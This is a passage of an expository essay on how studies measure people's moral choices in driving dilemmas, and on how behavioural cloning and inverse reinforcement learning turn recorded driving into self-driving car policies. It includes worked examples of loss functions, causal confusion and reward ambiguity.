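Virtual reality is expensive, and many researchers use written questions instead. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure*, tested whether using text changes people's choices. In their first study, 85 people chose between animals and people of different ages and sexes. Everyone saw some dilemmas as a road scene and others as text. About half wore a headset and had 4 to 4.4 seconds to choose, while the rest used an ordinary screen with no time limit. A second study, with 93 people, used only human victims and compared the same time limits with shorter ones of 1.2 and 1.6 seconds.

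Participants in both studies made largely the same choices, sparing children about 90 per cent of the time, women about 60 per cent and elderly people about 10 per cent. A time limit of about 4 seconds had no clear effect, which makes sense because people without a limit made 72 to 82 per cent of their choices that quickly anyway.

In the second study, participants spared elderly people more often in the road scenes than in the text. They may have felt more sympathy for a figure they could see, but some reported taking longer to tell elderly figures from other adults. If participants mistook some elderly figures for younger ones, the model would show a greater willingness to spare elderly people when the graphics had caused the difference.

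Under the shortest time limits, the effect of a victim's age on people's choices fell by roughly a third, about as much as random responding would produce in the 2017 experiment for a preference of 95 per cent. Again, running out of time should have made people stay in their lane more often, but it didn't. Sütfeld and colleagues couldn't tell whether participants pressed the wrong key, misjudged the victim's age or sex, or had to stop weighing the options too early.

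The omission bias appeared again in the first study, but it was small compared with the effects of age and sex. The second study was inconclusive about the bias. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that sitting in the driver's seat may make both options feel like causing harm, which would weaken the bias, but their data are not enough to confirm or rule this out.

Agreement between text surveys and virtual reality supports using the surveys, which are cheaper, to learn how people rank victims. It doesn't show that either method predicts what people do on a real road, because nobody gets hurt in either case.

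### When actions and answers differ

For some dilemmas, people give very different answers when they read the scenario than when they act in a simulation of it. In the footbridge trolley problem, the only way to save five people is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, gave 20 people a written version and another 20 a virtual one. Of those who read it, 20 per cent thought pushing was morally acceptable and 10 per cent said they would do it. Of those who stood on the virtual bridge with a joystick, 70 per cent pushed the man.

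Later experiments also found that more people push in virtual reality than approve of pushing in writing, though often by a smaller margin. Pucci and Gagliardi list one in which 54 per cent pushed and 41 per cent approved, and another in which the figures were 43 and 31 per cent. People may push more in virtual reality because they can see the five victims and hear them shout. But Francis and colleagues' participants also heard a voice telling them that they could push the large person, and to do it now if they were going to. Critics cited in the review object that the voice gave participants the idea of pushing. Some participants may have pushed because they thought the experimenters wanted them to, or because they had been given a joystick to push with.

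Sütfeld and colleagues point out that philosophers designed dilemmas like the footbridge so that obeying a rule against killing conflicts with saving more lives. In Sütfeld and colleagues' road dilemmas, people mainly have to compare the victims. Pushing a man in virtual reality feels very different from reading about it, but virtual reality may do little to change whether someone would rather save a child or a goat.

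Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave people a choice that seemed to have real victims. Each of 192 students entered a room with an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. After 20 seconds the five would get a painful shock, unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. No mouse was shocked, but the students learned this only afterwards. Of these students, 16 per cent did not press the button, compared with 34 per cent of 83 others who only read about the choice.

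Before facing the real cages, the students had answered ten written dilemmas. Their answers didn't significantly predict what they did, although such answers did predict choices about the hypothetical mice. Each extra point of approval for sacrificing one to save many, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 in the hypothetical version and 1.35 in the real one. Based on the reported test statistic, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.7, a range that includes both no link and a link as strong as the hypothetical one. The students were also, on average, 55 per cent sure that no shock would come, so they may have acted differently from people who fully expected one.

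In a later study by Bostyn's group, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants could let two people receive a real, painful shock or redirect it to a third person. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what people did. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the link "only very modest". The result weakens the claim that hypothetical answers have nothing to do with behaviour, but those answers can't reliably predict what one person will do.

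Participants then faced the same choice again, and about a third switched, most of them to share the pain more equally. "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before," one explained. A model that gives each victim a fixed value can't represent this concern for fairness over time, so it would treat the switches as random error. This is the reverse of the problem in the fast trials, where slips can look like weak values.

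People don't always behave better than their hypothetical answers suggest. Bostyn and colleagues cite *What we say and what we do* (2012), by Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues, which found that people were more willing to hurt others for money in a real situation than in a hypothetical one. Stated answers would make those people look kinder than they are, whereas the students' answers about mice made them look less willing to reduce the total harm than they were.

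The Australian studies of toads and lizards surveyed one group and watched another drive. Bostyn's method of questioning people and then observing the same people would better test whether drivers who say they brake for small animals do so.

### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of road dilemmas is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, the car can't avoid a fatal accident. Visitors see two pictures, one showing what happens if the car stays on course and the other if it swerves, and click on the outcome they prefer. A session has 13 dilemmas.

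The dilemmas vary nine factors: whether the victims are humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, men or women, young or old, fit or unfit, of high or low social status, and crossing legally or illegally, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them. Awad and colleagues calculated how much each factor changed the probability that visitors would spare a group, averaging over the others. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. In a choice between a young group and an old one, this means visitors spared the young group about three times in four.

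Sparing humans over pets was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing more lives and sparing the young. Men and more religious people favoured humans slightly more than others did, but no group the researchers studied favoured pets. MIT News reports that people around the world broadly agreed on all three, though the strength of the preferences varied between countries. Participants in the 2017 driving experiment also put people above animals, as do Germany's official rules for automated cars.

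Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that the Moral Machine forces people to discriminate. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about similar dilemmas, and gave about half of them the extra option of treating both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. When equal treatment was available, 97.9 per cent chose it. Without that option, someone who thinks the victims' sex shouldn't matter still has to pick a group, and a slight inclination towards saving women is enough to decide the choice. The large majority therefore shows that many people share this inclination, but doesn't show how strong it is.

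Bigman and Gray tested whether people picked equal treatment because it sounded nicer than killing anybody. They reworded the option to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features, and 92.6 per cent still wanted it to ignore gender. However, 53.1 per cent wanted the car to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers. The equal option doesn't specify which way the car should go. It could stay in its lane or choose at random.

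Bigman and Gray didn't include pets, so their results cast no doubt on the preference for humans. But that preference doesn't show how much more people value a human than a pet. Someone who thinks a person is worth two dogs and someone who thinks a person is worth a billion dogs will both save the person every time. The difference matters in ordinary driving, where the choice is usually between risks. Sütfeld and colleagues ask what a car should do if it can avoid killing a dog only by taking a 5 per cent risk of injuring a human. Forced choices between certain deaths don't provide enough information to decide.

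To measure the amount, researchers would have to vary the risk. Suppose a driver can save a dog from certain death by swerving, at a probability $r$ of killing a person. A driver who multiplies each harm by its probability will swerve if

$$v_{\text{dog}} > r \times v_{\text{person}},$$

where $v$ now stands for how much the driver cares about each life, and not for how consistently the driver chooses. If the driver accepts a risk of one in a million but refuses one in ten thousand, a person is worth between 10,000 and a million dogs to that driver. Pucci and Gagliardi describe four experiments that varied risk in this way for human victims. Participants had to decide whether a self-driving car should hit a wall, endangering its driver, or carry on towards five pedestrians, and their choices responded to the risk on both sides. The same design with a dog in the road would give a range for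 the dog, provided that participants believed the stated risks and had enough time to take them in.

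## What direct copying of actions preserves

Sütfeld and colleagues fitted a value to each obstacle in their simulator, then asked how far drivers' mistakes had distorted it. A car trained by behavioural cloning skips both steps and acts directly on a prediction of what drivers would do. Concern, habit, poor eyesight and haste all affect the car in the same way, by changing how often drivers took each action.

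### What the training minimises

The recordings contain $M$ pairs, each made up of a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that a driver took in it. A model with adjustable numbers $\theta$ turns the situation into a prediction $f_\theta(s_i)$, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how far the prediction was from the action. Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the average loss smallest:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_i, f_\theta(s_i)\big)$$

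Santana describes the two usual loss functions. If the driver chooses between a few options, such as yielding or carrying on, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the option the driver took. If the action is a number, such as a rate of braking, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted number and the driver's.

In the Las Vegas experiment, 28 per cent of drivers yielded. Suppose the model can't tell their situations apart from those of the drivers who carried on. It then has to give every driver the same probability of yielding, $p$, and the average loss is

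$$-0.28 \ln p - 0.72 \ln (1-p).$$

Suppose people take an action in 28% of the recordings of a situation, and a model trained to copy them gives that action probability $p$. The model's average log loss on those recordings is $-0.28\ln p - 0.72\ln(1-p)$, which is smallest when $0.28/p = 0.72/(1-p)$, so $p = 0.28$. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the predicted probability of any action approaches its share of the recordings of that situation. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) defines the probability of an action in a set of demonstrations as this share. When the recordings come from many people, the ideal result is the average of their individual probabilities, as *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows.

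The formula has no term for a driver's reasons. Drivers in two towns could yield equally often for different reasons. In the first town, every driver sees the pedestrian and 28 per cent think stopping is worth the delay. In the second, 70 per cent think so, but only 40 per cent of those notice the pedestrian in time, so again $0.7 \times 0.4 = 28$ per cent yield. Clones trained in the two towns would be identical. But a machine that always noticed pedestrians should yield to 28 per cent of them if it follows the first town's judgement about the delay, and to 70 per cent if it follows the second's.

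More detailed input lets the model learn separate rates for different situations. If the input includes the car's speed, the model can learn that drivers yield less at 30 miles per hour than at 20. If the pictures show a pedestrian's skin colour, it can learn the racial gap in yielding. It still learns only how often drivers yield in each group, and the two towns could differ in the same way within every group.

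### One set of recordings, three policies

Designers need a rule for turning a predicted probability into an action. The car can sample, yielding at random 28 per cent of the time, or it can take the most probable action, which here means never yielding.

A model trained with the squared loss outputs a single rate of braking. Suppose that drivers who yield brake at 3 metres per second squared and the others don't brake at all. The average loss for a predicted rate $b$ is $0.28(3-b)^2 + 0.72b^2$, which is smallest at

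$$b = 0.28 \times 3 = 0.84 \text{ metres per second squared.}$$

No driver braked at 0.84 metres per second squared. A car braking at 3 metres per second squared from 30 miles per hour stops in about 30 metres. If the clone starts braking from the same speed 40 metres before the crossing and holds its rate at 0.84, it reaches the crossing at about 24 miles per hour. The pedestrian may have taken the slowing as an invitation to cross.

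| How the car chooses | Where 28% of drivers yield | Where 57% yield, as in Japan in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the predicted probabilities | Yields 28% of the time | Yields 57% of the time |
| Takes the most probable action | Never yields | Always yields |
| Brakes at the average rate | 0.84 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² |

The same recordings can produce these three very different treatments of pedestrians. A setting called the temperature lets designers choose points in between, but the recordings don't determine which setting is right. The program usually raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature $\tau$ of 1 keeps the yielding rate at 28 per cent, 0.5 lowers it to 13 per cent and 0.25 lowers it to 2 per cent.

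How engineers score a model can also favour one of these policies. A common score measures the average distance between the path a model predicts and the one path the driver took. At the Las Vegas crossings, the single prediction that scores best on average is the path of a car that never yields, because most drivers took that path. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, a dataset from the self-driving company Waymo, object that several paths are often reasonable. Waymo instead had people rate three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10.

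Taking the most probable action can even remove behaviour that nearly everyone shares. Suppose 90 drivers in 100 yield, and they start braking at moments spread evenly over three seconds. A model that predicts an action every tenth of a second makes thirty predictions in that time, and three drivers start braking in each interval. Even in the last interval, only 3 of the 13 drivers who haven't yet braked start braking. If the pictures don't show who is about to brake, carrying on is the most probable action every time, and the car never yields. Predicting a whole manoeuvre at once avoids this problem.

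In Nathan Weaver's experiment, 2.6 per cent of drivers swerved and ran over a rubber turtle. If they did so deliberately, a clone that samples from the drivers' actions will aim at about one turtle in 38, while a clone that always takes the most probable action will never aim at one. A clone that averages the actions will drift 2.6 centimetres towards the turtle, if the drivers who aimed at it moved over by a metre and everyone else drove straight. Taking the most probable action looks best here, but it would also remove the behaviour of the 3 per cent of Ontario drivers who stopped to help, just as it removes that of the considerate minority at the crossing.

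### When the driver and the machine have different information

Suppose nine drivers in ten would brake for a turtle if they noticed it, but only four in ten notice it at dusk. Then $0.9 \times 0.4 = 36$ per cent brake. If the car's camera detects every turtle, the training data will pair most clear images of turtles with a driver who didn't brake. A clone that samples its actions from the learned distribution will therefore drive on past 64 per cent of the turtles it detects, although most of the drivers who didn't brake would have done so if they had noticed the turtle. Better cameras don't solve this, because the clone still learns to copy drivers who may not have seen the turtle.

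Drivers also use cues that the model lacks. A driver who has just seen a child run behind a parked van will slow down, even if the street looks empty in the camera image. If the model keeps no record of the child, nothing in its input explains why the driver slowed. The model may then learn to slow a little on every such street, or not at all.

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth et al., 2025) measured how much such mismatches harm driving performance in CARLA, a driving simulator. Researchers using CARLA usually train a camera-based model to copy a driving program that gets every object's position and speed directly from the simulator. The program reacts to pedestrians outside the cameras' view, and it can leave small gaps to other cars because it reads their exact speeds. Nguyen and colleagues limited the program to objects the cameras could show, made it slow down at night and in heavy rain, and widened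 its margins around oncoming cars.

The researchers then trained the same model on the same amount of data from the modified program. On 36 routes of about two kilometres, the model's average score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100. The score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. On very short routes it hardly changed, from 83.6 to 84.9. The program's own score stayed the same, so the modifications had made it easier to learn from without improving its driving, but researchers cannot modify human drivers in this way. Some of the model's gain may have come from the extra caution rather than from matching the information, since the researchers changed both together.

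### The brake light on the dashboard

A model can also predict drivers' actions well from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which two models learn to brake from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. The first model learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives, the light is off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

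The problem is hard to detect from the recordings. If a driver brakes once, for three seconds, in a minute of video at ten frames a second, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the frame where the braking starts and the one just after it ends. It is right on the other 598 frames, or 99.7 per cent of the time, but a car that followed it would never start to brake. Testing the model on fresh recordings wouldn't reveal the problem, because the light predicts braking there too.

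De Haan and colleagues also point to an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model given the car's recent positions as well as the current view predicted recorded driving better than a model without that history, but drove only about half as far. It averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other model, although the results varied a great deal. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) addresses a related failure, the inertia problem. In recordings, a stationary car is usually still stationary a moment later, so a clone that has stopped may never set off again.

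Engineers could expose the false cue by switching the light on and seeing whether the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues do something similar with a single network that can ignore any chosen set of its inputs. Each choice gives a different version of the driver, so 20 inputs give about a million versions, though the method doesn't have to try them all. The researchers compare versions by letting them drive, or by asking the demonstrator what to do where the versions disagree. Both comparisons require evidence that the original recordings don't contain.

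*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate hidden causes that the demonstrator knew about from those that nobody observed. They write the recorded action at time $t$ as

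$$a_t = \pi(s_t, u_t) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\pi$ is the driver's policy, $s_t$ is the recorded situation, $u_t$ is what only the driver could observe, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a disturbance. If the recorded action is the car's acceleration, a gust of headwind that lasts a few seconds is such a disturbance. The gust slows the car now and also slowed it a moment ago. A clone that receives the car's recent speeds will learn that slowing tends to follow slowing, and will treat the wind as part of what the driver intended. Collecting more recordings of the same kind doesn't remove this bias.

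Shao and colleagues note that recovering the driver's policy from such data is generally impossible without further assumptions. They assume that the disturbance adds to the action and fades within a known time. The situation from before the gust then helps to predict the present situation but contains no information about the gust, so the method can use it to separate the driver's intended action from the gust's effect. The method recovers the best estimate of the intended action that the recorded history allows. The driver's own habits and misjudgements remain in this estimate because they are part of $\pi$.

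### Small errors that grow

A clone's actions also affect which situations it meets next. If the car drifts 30 centimetres towards the kerb, it needs to steer back, but the recordings may contain few examples of this because drivers seldom drift so far. The clone's next prediction is then less reliable, and the car may drift further. Santana also lists delays, noisy sensors and demonstrators who hesitate or overshoot turns as causes of drift. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) adds that errors in the vehicle model and disturbances would cause drift even if the clone copied the driver perfectly.

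Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on a clone's total mistakes that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a clone makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step in the situations that drivers recorded. Over $T$ steps, isolated mistakes would add up to $T\epsilon$ on average. But one early mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step, so the total can be on the order of $T^2\epsilon$.

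For example, a clone that makes ten decisions a second and gets one in a thousand wrong averages 0.6 mistakes a minute if it always recovers at once. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it averages about 149 wrong decisions in the first minute. On most roads, fewer errors would accumulate than in this second case, because a car that is slightly off course can usually return.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that with the logarithmic loss, the shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the task, rather than its square, if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and a single policy covers the whole task. For demonstrators who act randomly, growth with the square of the length can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from. The Las Vegas drivers count as random in this sense because some yield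 and others don't in situations that the model can't tell apart.

Steering and braking add another difficulty, because a predicted steering angle is nearly always slightly off, whereas a chess program can pick exactly the move a player chose. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these errors can grow exponentially, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. An error of one centimetre that grew by 5 per cent every tenth of a second would reach 1.3 metres after ten seconds. In their simulation of a deliberately difficult system, doing nothing eventually performed better than every policy they had trained.

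The proof covers smooth policies that always give the same action in the same situation, and it applies to any algorithm that learns only from recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning. It describes the worst case, so a cloned car won't necessarily behave like this. More complex policies can avoid the problem. In the simulation, the errors were smaller for a policy that could represent several possible actions, and smaller still when it committed to four or eight actions at a time.

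Simple cloning also works if the demonstrations are varied enough. Drivers who wander within their lane and correct themselves may therefore teach recovery better than drivers who never wander. Santana describes another remedy, DAgger, in which the clone drives, a demonstrator supplies the right action for each situation it gets into, and engineers retrain it on the enlarged data. De Haan and colleagues point out that DAgger may be impossible when the situations are dangerous for a human driver.

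In an unfamiliar situation, the clone extrapolates, and its behaviour need not match drivers' values or habits. The car that brakes at 0.84 metres per second squared creates such a situation for itself. A few metres before the crossing, it is still moving at 24 miles per hour, and a pedestrian may have stepped out. Drivers who yielded had nearly stopped by that point, and those who didn't yield hadn't slowed, so neither group shows what to do next.

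### Near-collisions are rare

The moments that matter most for safety make up very little of the data. Xu and colleagues searched 6.39 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for unusual and difficult scenes. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1 per cent, and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of that, or roughly 2,000 miles. The researchers gave scenes with pedestrians their own category and grouped animals with furniture under foreign object debris. The logs include driving by both humans and Waymo's software, so not all of the scenes show what a person would do.

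Liu and Feng (2022), in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, explain why adding more ordinary driving data helps so little. At each step of training, a program estimates how to adjust the model by averaging over a sample of the data. If only a fraction $\rho$ of the data is relevant to safety, the rest contributes mostly noise. Under a simplifying assumption, the variance of the estimate is at least $1/\rho$ times what it would be if the program ignored the irrelevant data. They suggest that $\rho$ could be around one in a million.

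The training loss in cloning also gives little weight to such moments. Suppose one frame in a million calls for emergency braking at 8 metres per second squared, and the clone never brakes. This adds $8^2/1{,}000{,}000 = 0.000064$ to the average squared loss. Removing an error of 0.008 metres per second squared from every frame, which no passenger could feel, would reduce the loss as much as learning to brake in every emergency.

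The rare recordings of near-collisions probably also overrepresent drivers who were distracted or going too fast, because attentive drivers slow down early and avoid many near-collisions.

Liu and Feng suggest training on the rare events alone, with near-misses as well as crashes so that the model also learns from success. The clone's behaviour then depends on how engineers choose the clips. Adding more scenes with pedestrians doesn't change the share of drivers who yield in them. But if engineers keep every clip in which the driver yielded and discard half of the others, the clone's yielding rate rises from 28 to 44 per cent.

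### When a copy outperforms its drivers

A clone can still do better than the people it copies. If drivers take a bend up to 30 centimetres to either side of the best line, their average path will be close to that line. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar effect in chess by training models to predict the next move in games between online players, leaving out players above a chosen rating. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000 or 1300 played at about 1500.

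The chess models that outplayed the people they were trained on did so only at very low temperatures, where a model almost always plays its most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that samples from the equal-weight average of its demonstrators can't beat the best of them. Taking the most probable move works like a majority vote, in which other players' better moves outvote one player's blunder. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't improve on them. The researchers think this is because stronger players make less varied moves, so a vote has fewer individual blunders to remove.

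In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a larger gain with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each got 20 per cent of the facts right and made independent errors about the rest. A language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were spread over many alternatives, so the right answer could be the most common even if only a fifth of the experts gave it.

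When drivers can only brake or carry on, their errors can't scatter across many actions, and those who fail to notice the turtle all carry on. If 80 per cent of drivers notice it at noon and 90 per cent of those brake, then $0.9 \times 0.8 = 72$ per cent of all drivers brake. A clone that takes the most probable action will then always brake, which makes it more reliable than the average driver. At dusk only 36 per cent brake, so the same clone never does. It would make this error even if the drivers' lapses were completely independent of each other.

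Always picking the most probable action can also enlarge a bias that many drivers share. In Portland in 2016, the first car stopped for 59 per cent of white pedestrians and 49 per cent of Black pedestrians. If those rates are accurate, a clone that picks the most probable action and can distinguish the two groups would stop for every white pedestrian and no Black ones. The true rate for Black pedestrians may well have been slightly above half, in which case the clone would stop for everyone.

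Abreu and colleagues show that a model can sometimes overcome a widespread misconception if the people who know better supply more of the data. Lawyers, for instance, write more about law than other people do. Driving data isn't weighted toward better drivers in this way. People with poor night vision may drive less after dark, which helps a little, but recordings of turtles on the road come from whoever happens to be driving there.

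Chess also has an agreed goal, which is to win, so Zhang and colleagues could use a strong chess program to check that the majority's moves were better. At a crossing, following the majority instead of the 28 per cent who yield corrects an error only if yielding was the error, and the frequencies can't show whether it was.

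## Inferring a driver's weightings from actions

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example of a task for which people find it hard to write down exactly how to trade one aim against another. If inverse reinforcement learning can recover drivers' aims, a machine can pursue them with better sensors and faster braking, even on roads with no recorded driving.

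### Fitting the weights

Designers first list features, which are measurable things a driver might care about, such as seconds of delay, braking force and the risk to a pedestrian. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, so only the weights are unknown. A program starts with trial weights, predicts how a driver with those weights would behave, compares the prediction with recorded driving, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

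To make a prediction, the program needs a choice model. Suppose a driver can either yield or carry on. Let $w$ be the weight that the driver gives to the pedestrian's risk (or to the wait, if the pedestrian is safe on the kerb), and let $c$ be the cost of stopping in the same units. The usual model sets the log-odds of yielding at

$$\beta(w - c),$$

where $\beta$ is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably drivers take the option they value more.

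In Las Vegas, 28 per cent of drivers yielded. Assume that $\beta$ is 1 and $c$ is 2. If the program starts with a weight of zero, and in each round raises it by five times the gap between the recorded and predicted rates, it settles quickly:

| Round | Weight on the pedestrian | Predicted yielding | Gap to the recorded 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11.9% | 16.1 points |
| 2 | 0.80 | 23.2% | 4.8 points |
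| 3 | 1.04 | 27.7% | 0.3 points |
| 4 | 1.06 | 28.0% | 0 |

With many features, the program compares totals. It adds up the delay, hard braking and so on in the recorded drives, and looks for weights that would produce the same averages. Many policies can match the averages, so the program needs a way to choose between them. Maximum-entropy inference, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, picks the most random policy that still matches, so that it assumes no pattern beyond what the averages require. If every action has a certain outcome, the probability of a whole drive $\xi$ with feature totals $f(\xi)$ is then

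$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\theta \cdot f(\xi')}},$$

where $\theta$ is the list of weights. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, gives the rule for adjusting them. The program raises a weight if the recorded total for its feature is higher than the predicted total, and lowers it if the recorded total is lower. With one feature, this is the adjustment in the table.

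*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, 2026) applied the method to twenty people who drove small single-seat electric vehicles in pairs through an office while chatting. For each of 900 samples, a program generated possible paths for the next three seconds and treated the one closest to the driver's real path as the driver's choice. It then fitted weights for keeping the usual distance from the other vehicle, making progress, staying in lane and several other features.

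Morales and Ferreri note that larger weights describe a more deterministic driver, so the weights reflect both how much people care about something and how reliably they act on it. When software planned with the weights in a simulator, the two vehicles stayed in a formation suited to conversation 81 or 92 per cent of the time in a clear aisle, depending on the direction of travel. The people had done so 53 and 56 per cent of the time. They may have wanted to stay side by side more often but lacked the skill, or they may have been content to drift apart now and then.

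### The same formula in economics

Drivers approaching a crossing make a series of decisions, and braking now changes what they can do a second later. The model therefore has to include the future. Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, $p(s'|s,a)$ the probability that situation $s'$ follows, and $\gamma$ a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. The total value of an action is

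$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where $V$, the value of being in a situation, is

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_{a} e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

The driver takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

With two actions, the log-odds are again $\beta$ times the difference between their values. For each guess at the weights, the program calculates these values by working backwards from later situations. It then works forwards to predict how often drivers would reach each situation and what they would do there, before adjusting the weights.

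Economists had derived the same probabilities in another way. In the 1980s, John Rust extended the logit model, which economists already used for single choices, to choices made in sequence. He assumed that each option has an extra attraction or drawback that the person can see and the economist can't, and that the person always picks the best option overall. If these extras follow the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, the person's choices look random to the economist and have exactly the probabilities given by the formula. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two approaches are mathematically almost the same.

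Their interpretations differ, though, in a way that affects what a car should do. In the economists' version, the 28 per cent who yielded had good reasons that the data don't show. Perhaps they were in no hurry, or the pedestrian looked frail. In another version, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed in 2007, the randomness represents error. On that reading, with $w$ at 1.06 and $c$ at 2, yielding was a mistake, and a car that corrected drivers' mistakes would never yield. The yielding rate fits both versions equally well.

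The method has predicted behaviour well. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart's team correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes Pittsburgh taxi drivers took in trips held back from the fitting. Google Maps fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its recommended routes improved by 16 to 24 per cent on the company's measure. The fitted weights didn't have to match what the drivers cared about to achieve either result, because any weights that predict the same routes would have scored as well.

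### What a yielding rate leaves open

A yielding rate of 28 per cent corresponds to log-odds of $\ln(0.28/0.72) = -0.944$. With the cost of stopping fixed at 2, the weight is

$$w = 2 - \frac{0.944}{\beta},$$

so it depends on a number that nobody observed. It also depends on how many drivers saw the pedestrian. If 40 per cent never did, and none of those yielded, then the yielding rate among the rest was $0.28/0.6 \approx 47$ per cent, and their log-odds were only $-0.134$.

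| Rationality parameter | Drivers who saw the pedestrian | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All | 0.11 |
| 1 | All | 1.06 |
| 2 | All | 1.53 |
| 1 | 60% | 1.87 |

Every row predicts that 28 per cent of drivers yield, so more recordings from the same crossings can't distinguish between them. The halved values under time pressure in the driving simulator are ambiguous in the same way.

The ambiguity may be harmless. All four weights are below 2, so a machine that faced the same cost of stopping and always took the better option would carry on in every case. Changing $\beta$ can't alter this because it can't change the sign of $w - c$, but allowing for inattention can. If half the drivers had missed the pedestrian, 56 per cent of the others must have yielded. At a $\beta$ of 1, this gives $w = 2.24$, so the machine should always stop.

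Data from crossings where stopping costs 1 instead of 2 would help. If every driver were attentive, the model predicts that 39, 51 or 74 per cent would yield there for a $\beta$ of 0.5, 1 or 2, so the observed rate would identify $\beta$. But if the bottom row of the table is correct, 42 per cent would yield. An analyst who wrongly assumed that every driver had seen the pedestrian could fit the rates at both costs perfectly with a $\beta$ of 0.63 and a weight of 0.50, far from the true weight of 1.87. The analyst would need data at a third cost to discover the mistake. If stopping were free, the analyst would expect 58 per cent to yield, but only 52 per cent would.

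Even this assumes that drivers are equally attentive in all three cases, however much they lose by stopping. On real roads, that loss varies mostly with speed and traffic, which also affect what drivers notice.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include the function that gives zero to everything, because every policy is equally good under it. A common remedy, which Martin describes in a university lecture on the method, is to prefer rewards that put the demonstrator's action well ahead of the second-best one. This excludes the zero reward, but it assumes that drivers have strong preferences, and whether they do is part of what the designer wanted to find out.

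The logit model rules out zero weightings more convincingly, because a driver who cared about nothing would yield half the time and the recorded rate is 28 per cent. The model infers the size of a preference from how often drivers deviate from the better option. If they always took the better option, a recording would show only which side of the turtle inequality was larger. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes perfectly consistent demonstrators for this reason. However, the inferred size depends on an assumption about how people deviate.

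Many non-zero rewards also fit. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that the logarithm of the observed probabilities is always one of them. At the crossing, with a $\beta$ of 1, this reward is $\ln 0.28 = -1.27$ for yielding and $\ln 0.72 = -0.33$ for carrying on. Every situation then has a future value of zero, since $\ln(0.28 + 0.72) = 0$, so a driver with this reward would never need to look ahead. The reward fits the observed probabilities perfectly but contains no more information than a behavioural clone.

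A designer can also add points for entering a situation and take them away again on leaving it. For any function $h$ that gives each situation a number, the new reward is

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,h(s') - h(s).$$

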